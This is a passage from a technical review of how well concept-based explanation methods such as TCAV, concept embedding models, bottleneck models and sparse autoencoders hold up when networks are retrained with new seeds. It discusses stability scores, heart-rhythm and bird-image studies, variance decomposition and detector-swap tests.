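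Raman and colleagues also grouped the bird concepts by similarity. A group from the label basis contained white breast, white underpart and white belly, along with several grey parts of the wing and tail. A group from TCAV combined small head, white breast, grey crown and striped tail. They see no pattern in the groups from TCAV or the CEM, although four of the seven concepts in the one CEM group they show are yellow body parts. One group from one run is not enough to tell whether the CEM's groups have a pattern.

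#### Chest X-rays

On CheXpert, TCAV's scores of 0.26 and 0.21 are again those expected from unrelated bases. The CEM did better, with a stability of 0.44, which matches Concept2Vec's and falls to 0.25 after correction for chance. So the CEM recovered some of the same relations in every run, but most of the neighbours still changed.

The CEM's robustness was 0.50, no lower than its stability, so the flipped labels and noisy images did no measurable harm beyond what a new seed would do.

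#### Simple shapes

Both methods were clearly more stable than chance on dSprites. The CEM scored 0.71 and TCAV 0.56, against a chance level of about 0.17. Raman and colleagues describe the stability of both as low, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. Their description fits robustness better. TCAV was the most robust of the four bases, at 0.40. The CEM's average of 0.24 was only slightly above chance, and its scores varied so much between runs that it's unclear whether the difference is real.

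The label basis is supposed to be the ideal, yet its robustness on dSprites was 0.19, less than half of TCAV's. This may be because Raman and colleagues sampled all the images from ten combinations of concepts. If each combination supplied 250 of the 2,500 training images, the number of images on which any two concepts' labels differ would be a multiple of 250, and many concepts would tie as nearest neighbour. Flipping 1% of the labels changes this number by a slightly different amount for each pair, typically about seven images more or less than average, which is enough to break the ties in a new way.

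If this is right, the low score is weak evidence of the label basis's quality, and dSprites is a poor test of robustness for any method whose vectors closely follow the labels. Concept2Vec, the other basis built from labels, had the lowest robustness of all.

### Why TCAV was stable but not robust on coloured MNIST

On coloured MNIST, TCAV scores 1.00 for stability and 0.12 for robustness. It could get the perfect stability score whatever the network has learned, because each digit always has its own colour in this dataset. The images that show "digit 2" are therefore exactly the images that show "colour 2". If TCAV also receives the same comparison examples for both concepts, it fits the same CAV twice, apart from any randomness in the software, and the two concepts are nearest neighbours.

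The two concepts no longer have the same examples in the robustness test, because it flips the labels of each concept separately. With ten equally common digits, 6,000 of the 60,000 training images show a 2. After 1% of the labels have flipped, about 6,480 images carry the label "digit 2", and 540 of these show some other digit. "Colour 2" also gains about 540 wrongly labelled images, nearly all of them different from the ones added to "digit 2". The noise added to the images can't separate the two concepts by itself, since both would still have the same examples.

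In the original data, every concept's nearest neighbour was its partner, so a robustness of 0.12 means that only about 12% of the concepts kept their partner as nearest neighbour in the altered data. The drop is surprisingly large, because about 91% of the images labelled "digit 2" are still labelled "colour 2". If the CAVs were differences of means over all training images, the partners would have stayed much closer to each other than to any other concept.

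The drop suggests that the fit was sensitive to individual mislabelled images. A linear separator in a space with thousands of dimensions can often fit even the wrong labels, and each mislabelled image tilts the boundary. Fitting the CAVs to a small sample of images would increase this sensitivity. Raman and colleagues don't report the classifier, layer, or number of images they used, so it's unclear how much of the drop a different fitting method would have prevented.

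The test was harder for the CEM because it has separate generators for "digit 2" and "colour 2", so identical labels don't guarantee identical vectors. Even so, 87% of the concepts had their partner as nearest neighbour, compared with about 5% by chance. Raman and colleagues rightly present the remaining 13% as a surprising failure in such a simple setting. But TCAV's 100% was nearly automatic, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method represents digits and colours better. After the small change to the data, the CEM kept 80% of its neighbours.

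A dataset in which digits and colours agree only most of the time would be more informative, because the two sets of examples would no longer coincide. Raman and colleagues trained CEMs on data with agreement rates from 0% to 100%, but they didn't measure stability. Concept accuracy, class accuracy and the benefit of corrections all rose with the agreement rate. They justify this experiment by saying that all the concept-based models had stable and robust representations on coloured MNIST, which does not fit TCAV's robustness of 0.12.

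### What could have caused the low scores

Raman and colleagues suggest that both methods fluctuate by nature. TCAV builds its separators from activations, which can differ even between similar images, and a CEM's vectors may fluctuate between images and between training iterations. They did not test this possibility.

Differences between images can't be the whole explanation, because every run uses the same training images. If a gull's "grey wing" vector differs from a pigeon's in the same way in every run, the average over both is also the same in every run.

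The experiment did not refit the CAVs on a fixed VGG16 with new reference concepts or retrain VGG16 with the same reference concepts, two tests that could together isolate the causes for TCAV. Several details of the experiment's design could also have lowered the scores.

#### Three random reference concepts

A concept's CAV depends on the reference concepts it is compared with, so drawing new ones could change the neighbours even if the network stayed the same. With 111 other bird concepts to choose from, two draws of three concepts each usually have none in common.

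As an example, three concepts could have average activations of (4, 1) for "grey wing", (4, 2) for "grey tail" and (1, 4) for "yellow head". The CAVs here are unscaled differences of means.

| Concept | Reference average, run 1 | CAV, run 1 | Reference average, run 2 | CAV, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wing | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Grey tail | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
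| Yellow head | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |

"Grey wing" is closest to "grey tail" in the first run and identical to "yellow head" in the second, although the network's representation of each concept does not change between runs.

The example assumes that each concept gets its own references in the second run. The perfect stability on coloured MNIST counts against this, since separate references would often have moved "digit 2" and "colour 2" away from each other. If all concepts in a run share the same references, as in the first run of the example, the references matter less. Subtracting the same vector from every concept's average doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them. It still changes the cosine similarities, and its effect on a fitted separator could be more complicated. The random references therefore plausibly cause some of TCAV's instability, but probably not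 all of it.

#### Short training on few images

The bird CEMs trained for 25 epochs on 4,796 photographs, or about 120,000 examples counting repeats, compared with 1.5 million for coloured MNIST. The bird task is also far harder, with about 24 training photographs per species. There is little reason to expect a CEM that hasn't yet learned to recognise grey wings to represent them the same way in every run. Raman and colleagues don't report how accurately these CEMs predicted the concepts. They trained bird models for up to 100 epochs in a later test, but give no stability scores for the longer training.

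However, the amount of training alone doesn't explain the pattern. On dSprites, 25 epochs come to only 62,500 examples, and the CEM's stability was 0.71. The four datasets differ in size, difficulty, number of concepts and how strongly the concepts are correlated, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most. Training the same bird model on different numbers of photographs would be a better test.

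#### Averaged vectors

To compute the stability score for a CEM, the many vectors for each concept are averaged into one. The paper's main text describes an average over the vectors that the CEM passes to the label predictor, but its appendix describes an average over only the active vectors. The two averages are nearly the same if the model confidently detects the concept, but they can differ a lot if the model often misses the concept, as an undertrained model might.

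Averaging also doesn't put different concepts into the same coordinates, so two CEMs that work in nearly the same way can give a concept different neighbours. A stability of 0.03 on the birds therefore shows only that distances between averaged vectors are not repeatable, and the models may still have used the concepts in the same way. The CEM's stability of 0.87 on coloured MNIST is evidence that the coordinates can line up fairly well, at least when pairs of concepts have identical labels and training data are plentiful.

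### Filling in unknown concepts from their neighbours

Raman and colleagues also tested whether the relations in a concept basis are useful. When a person corrects some of a CEM's concepts, the others normally keep their predicted values. Raman and colleagues instead filled in an uncorrected concept $j$ from the corrected concepts closest to it:

$$\hat c_j = \frac{1}{|I(j)|}\sum_{m \in I(j)} c_m.$$

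Here $I(j)$ is the set of nearest corrected concepts (apparently ten), and $c_m$ is 1 if the person confirmed concept $m$ and 0 if they ruled it out.

Suppose a person looking at a gull confirms "grey wing" and "grey back" and rules out "yellow head". With two neighbours, a good basis would fill in "grey tail" from the wing and the back, giving it a value of 1. If a bad basis treats "yellow head" and "grey wing" as the nearest concepts, the value is 0.5, and the label predictor may receive a worse value than the CEM's own prediction. To limit this, the full method gives more weight to the CEM's prediction when none of the corrected concepts is similar enough.

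For the birds, they divided the 112 concepts into 28 groups of mutually exclusive concepts. They corrected between 0 and 28 randomly chosen groups, in steps of four, and used three seeds. The label basis improved accuracy when they had corrected between 20% and 80% of the groups. Below that range, there were too few corrections to infer the remaining concepts from, and above it, few concepts remained to be inferred. The TCAV and CEM bases lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

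With the label basis, bird models did better after 50 epochs of training than after 100 epochs without it, so the label basis could replace some training.

The label basis also generally helped on coloured MNIST and dSprites, but only after Raman and colleagues had weakened the models. They trained the models on 10% of each dataset, and for just one epoch on dSprites, because fully trained models made no mistakes that a person could correct. On CheXpert, correcting concepts had little effect on accuracy.

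This test favours the label basis, because guessing whether a bird has a grey tail depends on how often grey tails occur with grey wings, and the label basis records this directly. Raman and colleagues support the label basis with a theorem that bounds the number of images needed for similarities between label vectors to approach the true co-occurrence rates. The bound is inversely proportional to the lowest co-occurrence rate between any two concepts. The bird data include mutually exclusive concepts, for which that rate is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these data and the measured accuracy is better evidence.

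The losses with TCAV and CEM bases are what one would expect when neighbours are no better than chance. The test lacked a useful control, a basis of random vectors, which might have done equally badly. The result doesn't mean that ordinary corrections to a CEM are harmful. The damage comes from adding a step that relies on distances between average vectors, which a CEM doesn't normally use for prediction. Filling in missing concepts directly from the labels avoids the problem.

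### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment. In the closest later study, *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten ordinary concept bottleneck models with different seeds, all based on a pretrained vision transformer. They listed each model's ten most important concepts according to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs.

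On the bird data, these lists contained 51 different concepts. Ten identical lists would contain 10, and ten random lists drawn from 112 concepts would contain about 68, so the lists were closer to random than to identical. The count includes only models with nearly the same error as the best one. If that left fewer than ten lists, random lists would contain fewer than 68 concepts, and the agreement would be even weaker. The concept predictions agreed better. For two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, the average cosine similarity between different models' predictions was 0.80. Feng and colleagues did not compare neighbours or include CEMs, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the stability scores from 2024.

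In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) compared a CEM with an ordinary bottleneck model on bird images. They sorted the image network's filters into 16 groups by how similarly they responded, then checked whether the filters relevant to a concept were in the same group. On average, a concept's main group contained 17% of its relevant filters in the CEM and 41% in the bottleneck model. This suggests that the CEM's evidence for a concept is more scattered, but each figure comes from a single training run.

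Research on other kinds of concepts suggests that a replication should check whether some concepts are much more stable than others. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five sparse autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations, each with 4,096 learned concepts. The average similarity between runs was only 0.16, but the concepts that contributed most to the activations were almost identical in every run. Raman and colleagues give every concept the same weight and publish only the average, so the ten or so neighbours that two CEMs shared on the bird dataset could all belong to three or four stable concepts, or they could be scattered across the concepts by chance.

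A replication should also vary the starting point of training. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports an average concept similarity of about 0.89 for two bird classifiers that started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the seed for further training, compared with about 0.80 for classifiers that started from differently pretrained networks. A shared starting point might therefore make CEMs more repeatable too. Raman and colleagues used a ResNet in the CEMs for their correction test, but they don't report whether it was pretrained.

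## Which findings survive retraining

Retraining a network changes the activations and gradients that TCAV uses, but some findings still repeat. Predictions of labelled concepts repeat well if training gives the concept labels enough weight. The direction of a TCAV result is less dependable, although the evidence for this is thin.

### Five copies of a heart-rhythm network

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, in 10-second windows from 84 heart recordings, each about a day long. On patients it had not seen, the network ranked a window with the disorder above one without it 97.6% of the time. They then trained four more copies on the same data, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

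They took three concepts from the dataset's annotations: irregular spacing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. Testing each concept at three depths gives nine findings per network. For each finding, they fitted 200 CAVs by logistic regression, each on a new sample of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without. They compared the TCAV scores with those of CAVs fitted to randomly labelled windows. A finding is positive if the concept's scores are higher than the random ones and negative if they are lower.

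Atrial fibrillation makes heartbeats irregular, so a CAV for irregularity could just separate windows with the disorder from those without it. To prevent this, Jennah and colleagues fitted the CAVs only to windows without the disorder. With this control, eight of the nine findings were significant in the original network.

The table shows how many of the five networks gave a significant positive (+) or negative (−) result. The rest gave no significant result.

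| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeats | 5 + | 2 +, 2 − | 3 + |
| Ectopic beats | 5 + | 3 +, 2 − | 4 + |
| Distance to a rhythm change | 2 +, 3 − | 4 − | 2 +, 2 − |

Jennah and colleagues count three findings as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. Under their rule, a finding replicates if it is significant and has the same direction in the original network and all four copies. It reverses if it is significant in the original and significant in the opposite direction in at least one copy. Everything else is inconclusive. By this rule, only two findings replicate. The third, distance to a rhythm change, was not significant at the middle layer of the original network, so it should be inconclusive, even though its direction was the same in all five networks.

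The rule reports a reversal if even one copy's result contradicts the original, but a replication only if the results from all five networks match. Suppose a finding has the same direction in 90% of all networks one could train, and is always significant. All five results would match only 59% of the time, so the rule would report a reversal in the other 41%. In each of the four reversals here, at least two copies contradicted the original, and in two of them three copies did, so none of the reversals depends on a single odd network.

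Replicating a finding in a few networks also leaves wide uncertainty about how often it holds. Even if the direction is the same in all five of five networks, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with the direction holding in only 55% of networks.

If each network had an even chance of giving either direction, all five would agree on about one finding in sixteen. Including non-significant results, they agreed on three of the nine. The other six split three to two or four to one, as would usually happen by chance. So something about the early layer probably repeats, at least for irregular and ectopic beats, but most of the findings deeper in the network look close to arbitrary.

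The reversals may be small. Jennah and colleagues give only the direction and significance for the retrained copies, not their scores. With 200 refits and a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.03 from the random CAVs is about three standard errors, so a change from 0.53 to 0.47 could count as a reversal. Scores at the final layer can also reverse easily if the network's last step is a single linear layer, as is common, because each refit then gives a score of 0 or 1 and a slight change in the CAV's direction can flip it.

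Logistic regression may also contribute, because a separator's TCAV score depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the units. Repeating the analysis with the difference of means would test this. The evidence so far is one small case, with one network design and one dataset. It shows that a significant finding can reverse after retraining, but Jennah and colleagues don't claim to know how often that happens.

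### Why refits on one network cannot reveal this

The negative result for distance to a rhythm change at the final layer looked the most convincing of the findings in the original network. It was highly significant with and without the control for atrial fibrillation, yet two of the four copies gave a significant positive result. The 200 refits did not reveal this disagreement, and increasing their number to 20,000 would not have revealed it either.

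To see why, write the TCAV score from refit $r$ on network $m$ as

$$T_{mr} = \mu + B_m + W_{mr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all networks one could train, $B_m$ is how far network $m$ lies from that average, and $W_{mr}$ is the variation between refits. If $B$ has standard deviation $\sigma_B$ and $W$ has standard deviation $\sigma_W$, the average over $M$ networks with $s$ refits each has the variance

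$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Ms}.$$

More refits shrink only the term with $\sigma_W$. The table assumes $\sigma_B = 0.15$ and $\sigma_W = 0.10$, which are invented but plausible values.

| Networks | Refits per network | CAVs in total | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.07 |

Five CAVs from five networks give a better estimate of $\mu$ than 200 CAVs from one network. An analyst with only one network can't discover this from the scores, because all 200 contain the same $B_m$, which cancels in any comparison between them. Their spread gives a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{200} = 0.007$, which is about 20 times too small as a margin of error for $\mu$.

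The significance test also doesn't account for variation between retrained networks. Suppose a concept has no consistent direction, so that $\mu$ is exactly 0.5. With 200 refits, a network's average would be significant under the test Kim and colleagues proposed if it differed from 0.5 by more than about 0.016. Under the same assumptions, about nine in ten networks would pass, half with a positive result and half with a negative one.

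Wenkmann and Garreau's recommendation to average several runs is still sound for its purpose. Their theory, like that of *α-TCAV*, treats the network as fixed and so deals only with $\sigma_W$. An auditor who has to approve one particular network needs nothing else, because $B_m$ is then part of the answer. That network may really respond to the concept differently from others trained the same way. Problems arise when somebody concludes from one network that networks trained on heart recordings use irregular beats in a certain way, or applies an audit to the next version.

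Subtracting $\sigma_W^2/s$ from the variance of the network averages gives an estimate of $\sigma_B^2$. With only five networks, this estimate is rough. If the averages follow a normal distribution and each rests on many refits, the true $\sigma_B$ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times its estimated value.

### Stronger designs, mostly for other explanations

TCAV's concept rankings also changed between seeds in Rahman and colleagues' melanoma classifiers. Studies that separate the two sources of variation more carefully have used other explanation methods.

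Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, gave the trained model and the explanation method separate seeds. SHAP fills in missing inputs from a random sample of the data, much as TCAV draws random examples. With five seeds of each kind, retraining generally changed the explanations more than the choice of sample did on datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, and less on datasets with about 45,000. This may be because more data leave less room for training runs to differ, but there were exceptions, and with only four datasets, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

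*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five training seeds with five explanation seeds for networks that analyse online courses. Importance scores varied much more with the training seed than with the explanation seed, which made almost no difference for two courses. A stable explanation of one network therefore did not indicate what the explanation would be after retraining.

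Complete reversals also occur outside TCAV. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines explanations that decode an image network patch by patch. Three seeds of one training setup produced an aligned pattern, an inverted pattern and no usable pattern. These results don't quantify reversals in TCAV, but they make it less likely that the heart-rhythm network is an isolated case.

### Swapping concept detectors between runs

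Concept predictions are easier to compare across runs. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained bottleneck models with different seeds and connected the concept detector from one run to the classifier from another. If "grey wing" means the same thing in both runs, the combined model should work about as well as the originals.

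On the CUB birds, swapping classifiers between models barely reduced accuracy. Five models with one number per concept had an average accuracy of 70.7% with their own classifiers and 70.2% over the 20 swapped pairs, an average loss of 0.49 percentage points. Accuracy depended more on the quality of the detector than on the choice of classifier. The weakest detector reached only 66% to 68% with every classifier, including its own, while the other four stayed between 70% and 72% with any classifier.

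Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez state that detectors from different seeds agreed on 95.7% of concept activations, but their results table defines that figure as agreement with the concept labels. Under either definition, the detectors largely agree with each other, because two detectors that each match 95.7% of the labels must agree on at least 91.4% of them. The detectors were still right 91% of the time when photographs with and without each concept counted equally, so the agreement does not come only from concepts that are absent in most photographs.

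These averages can hide large disagreements about individual photographs. For a groove-billed ani, the five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species, and the disagreement about leg colour accounted for a substantial part of its uncertainty about the species. Averaging the five models' predictions raised accuracy to 77.6%, so extra training runs can improve predictions as well as show which concepts are unreliable.

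The bird test is fairly easy because a classifier given CUB's majority-vote labels identifies the species almost perfectly. The concept loss also had a weight of 1, which was enough to keep the detectors close to the labels.

#### Weak concept labels

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez then reduced this weight on synthetic images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. The table gives class accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 20%.

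| Weight of the concept loss | Own classifier | Swapped, ordinary training | Swapped, five classifiers | Swapped, five classifiers and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 26 | 49 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 21 | 27 | 30 |

At the lowest weight, the ordinary models still classified almost every image correctly with their own classifiers, but their concept predictions matched the labels only 52% of the time, so the value labelled "red" no longer indicated red. Each detector had learned an encoding specific to its own classifier, and another run's classifier usually couldn't use it. Accuracy varied widely between the swapped pairs (standard deviation about 24 points) because some runs happened to learn similar encodings.

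The last two columns show the remedy proposed by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, who train one detector with five classifiers at once so that a code that helps only one classifier brings little benefit. Linear classifiers with the same inputs would converge on the same solution, so each training step sets a different random fifth of the concept values to zero for each classifier. A second stage penalizes strong dependence of the class prediction on unreliable concepts, those that the detector predicts poorly or on which detectors from different seeds disagree.

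With a weight of 0.1, the penalty roughly doubled swapped accuracy, but the concept predictions still matched the labels only 62% of the time. With a weight of 0.01, it barely helped. On the bird data there was little to fix, and the penalty lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2%. Raising the concept weight to 1 completely solved the problem on the synthetic images, and this looks like the better choice when the labels are trustworthy. The penalty is more interesting for noisy labels, such as those written by a language model, because a high concept weight would train the detector to reproduce the errors.

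#### Why numbers can be swapped more easily than vectors

In an ordinary bottleneck model, "grey wing" is one number at a fixed position, and the labels push it towards 1 or 0 in every run. Reversing the scale or swapping two concepts would increase the concept loss. A classifier from another run therefore receives roughly the kind of inputs it was trained on.

Concept embedding models have no such guarantee, since each run can arrange its concept vectors differently. Two runs could find grey wings in the same photographs and still fail a swap test. The bird results from the swap test are therefore compatible with those of Raman and colleagues, who found that the neighbours of averaged concept vectors repeated no better than chance. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez leave concept embedding models to future work. A fair swap test for these models would first have to align the vectors separately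 for each concept.

### Hidden information can repeat too

A successful swap doesn't prove that the detector passes on only the concepts, because two detectors could encode the same extra information in the same way. Informal experiments on CUB suggest that this happens. They used each photograph's original labels instead of a majority vote within the species, so the labels no longer determined the species. Bottleneck models trained jointly on concepts and species reached about 70% accuracy, while models whose detectors learned only from the concept labels reached about 40%. When the true labels replaced the joint models' concept values, accuracy fell to about 15%. Those values must have contained a lot of information about the species that the labels lack.

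The classifier from one run could use the concept values from another run almost as well as its own. The runs added different new layers to the same pretrained image network. In a basic test with networks trained from scratch, the hidden information did not match between runs, although those networks were also much less accurate. Shared pretraining seems to be the main reason for the match.

This complicates the swap test, because Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also started their detectors from pretrained weights, so shared hidden information could in principle have helped their swapped bird models. But their classifiers were still more than 98% accurate on the true labels. A classifier that relied on hidden information would have failed there, as those in the informal experiments did. Their CUB result is therefore good evidence that the concepts themselves repeat.

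On the synthetic images, runs that shared pretraining still developed different codes when the concept labels had little weight. Something similar happened in the informal experiments when two models used different weights for the concept loss. With equal loss weights, the codes were similar but not identical, since a small network still correctly identified which of two models had produced a set of concept values in 82% to 98% of cases.

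A swap test only checks whether two runs use the same encoding, so anyone who uses one should also replace the predicted concepts with the true labels to check whether that encoding matches the labelled concepts. Learning what survives a complete retraining would also require repeating the pretraining.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different concepts

Two bottleneck models that predict the same concepts can still give those concepts different weights in their classifiers. A task's Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on it. To search this set, Feng and colleagues put ten bottleneck models on top of one frozen, pretrained network and gave each model its own small set of trainable weights. Training reduced the largest loss among the ten and penalised similarity between their concept predictions.

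The table compares these models with ten ordinary ones that differ only in their seed, using AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. Importance similarity is the average cosine similarity between two models' lists of SHAP scores, one score per concept.

| | Ordinary seeds | Diversified models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| Class accuracy | 90.1% | 91.9% |
| Importance similarity | 0.96 | 0.11 |
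| Different concepts in the ten top-ten lists | 41 | 58 |

Models can classify accurately and predict concepts correctly but still give very different explanations. The diversified models were slightly better at naming the animal, yet their importance scores had almost nothing in common. For one photograph of a tiger, they largely agreed on which concepts were present, but one relied mainly on visual concepts such as "orange", while "meat" dominated the explanation from another.

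But Feng and colleagues trained these models to differ, so their differences show how much models can vary on the same data rather than how much they usually vary between seeds. Models trained the ordinary way with different seeds had nearly identical importance scores, with a similarity of 0.96.

The last row of the table seems to contradict this, since the ordinary models' top-ten lists together contained 41 different concepts, whereas identical lists would contain only 10. A few concepts probably have large scores in every model, while many others are nearly tied, so tiny changes decide which of these others enter the list. The same could be true of the bird models that Feng and colleagues trained with ordinary seeds, whose lists contained 51 concepts. If so, top-ten lists alone make retraining look more disruptive than it is.

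The diversified models differed mainly in the last few blocks of the network, while the strongest directions in their early layers stayed closely aligned. Ordinary retraining may produce a similar pattern. *Visual perception of liquids* reports on 100 networks trained with different initial weights and data orders. Their activations were very similar, and in the first layer the similarity was just below the maximum of 1. This fits the two early-layer findings that replicated in the heart-rhythm study, although a third reversed.

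### Features found without concept labels

Sparse autoencoders learn their own features without concept labels. Studies of their seeds usually keep the network fixed and retrain only the autoencoder, so they are closer to refitting CAVs than to retraining networks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted two autoencoders with 131,000 features to the language model Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only 30% of their features, counting a feature as shared if its matched vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Smaller sets of features repeat better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, matched 93% of features across five seeds with sets of 15, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share fell from 92% with 512 features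 to 55% with 32,768. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that about half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstructed activations. As a group, these features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders had probably divided a shared region along different axes. Features that are easy to describe can also be unstable. Autoencoders fitted to an untrained network with random weights could produce such features, and most of those did not reappear with another seed.
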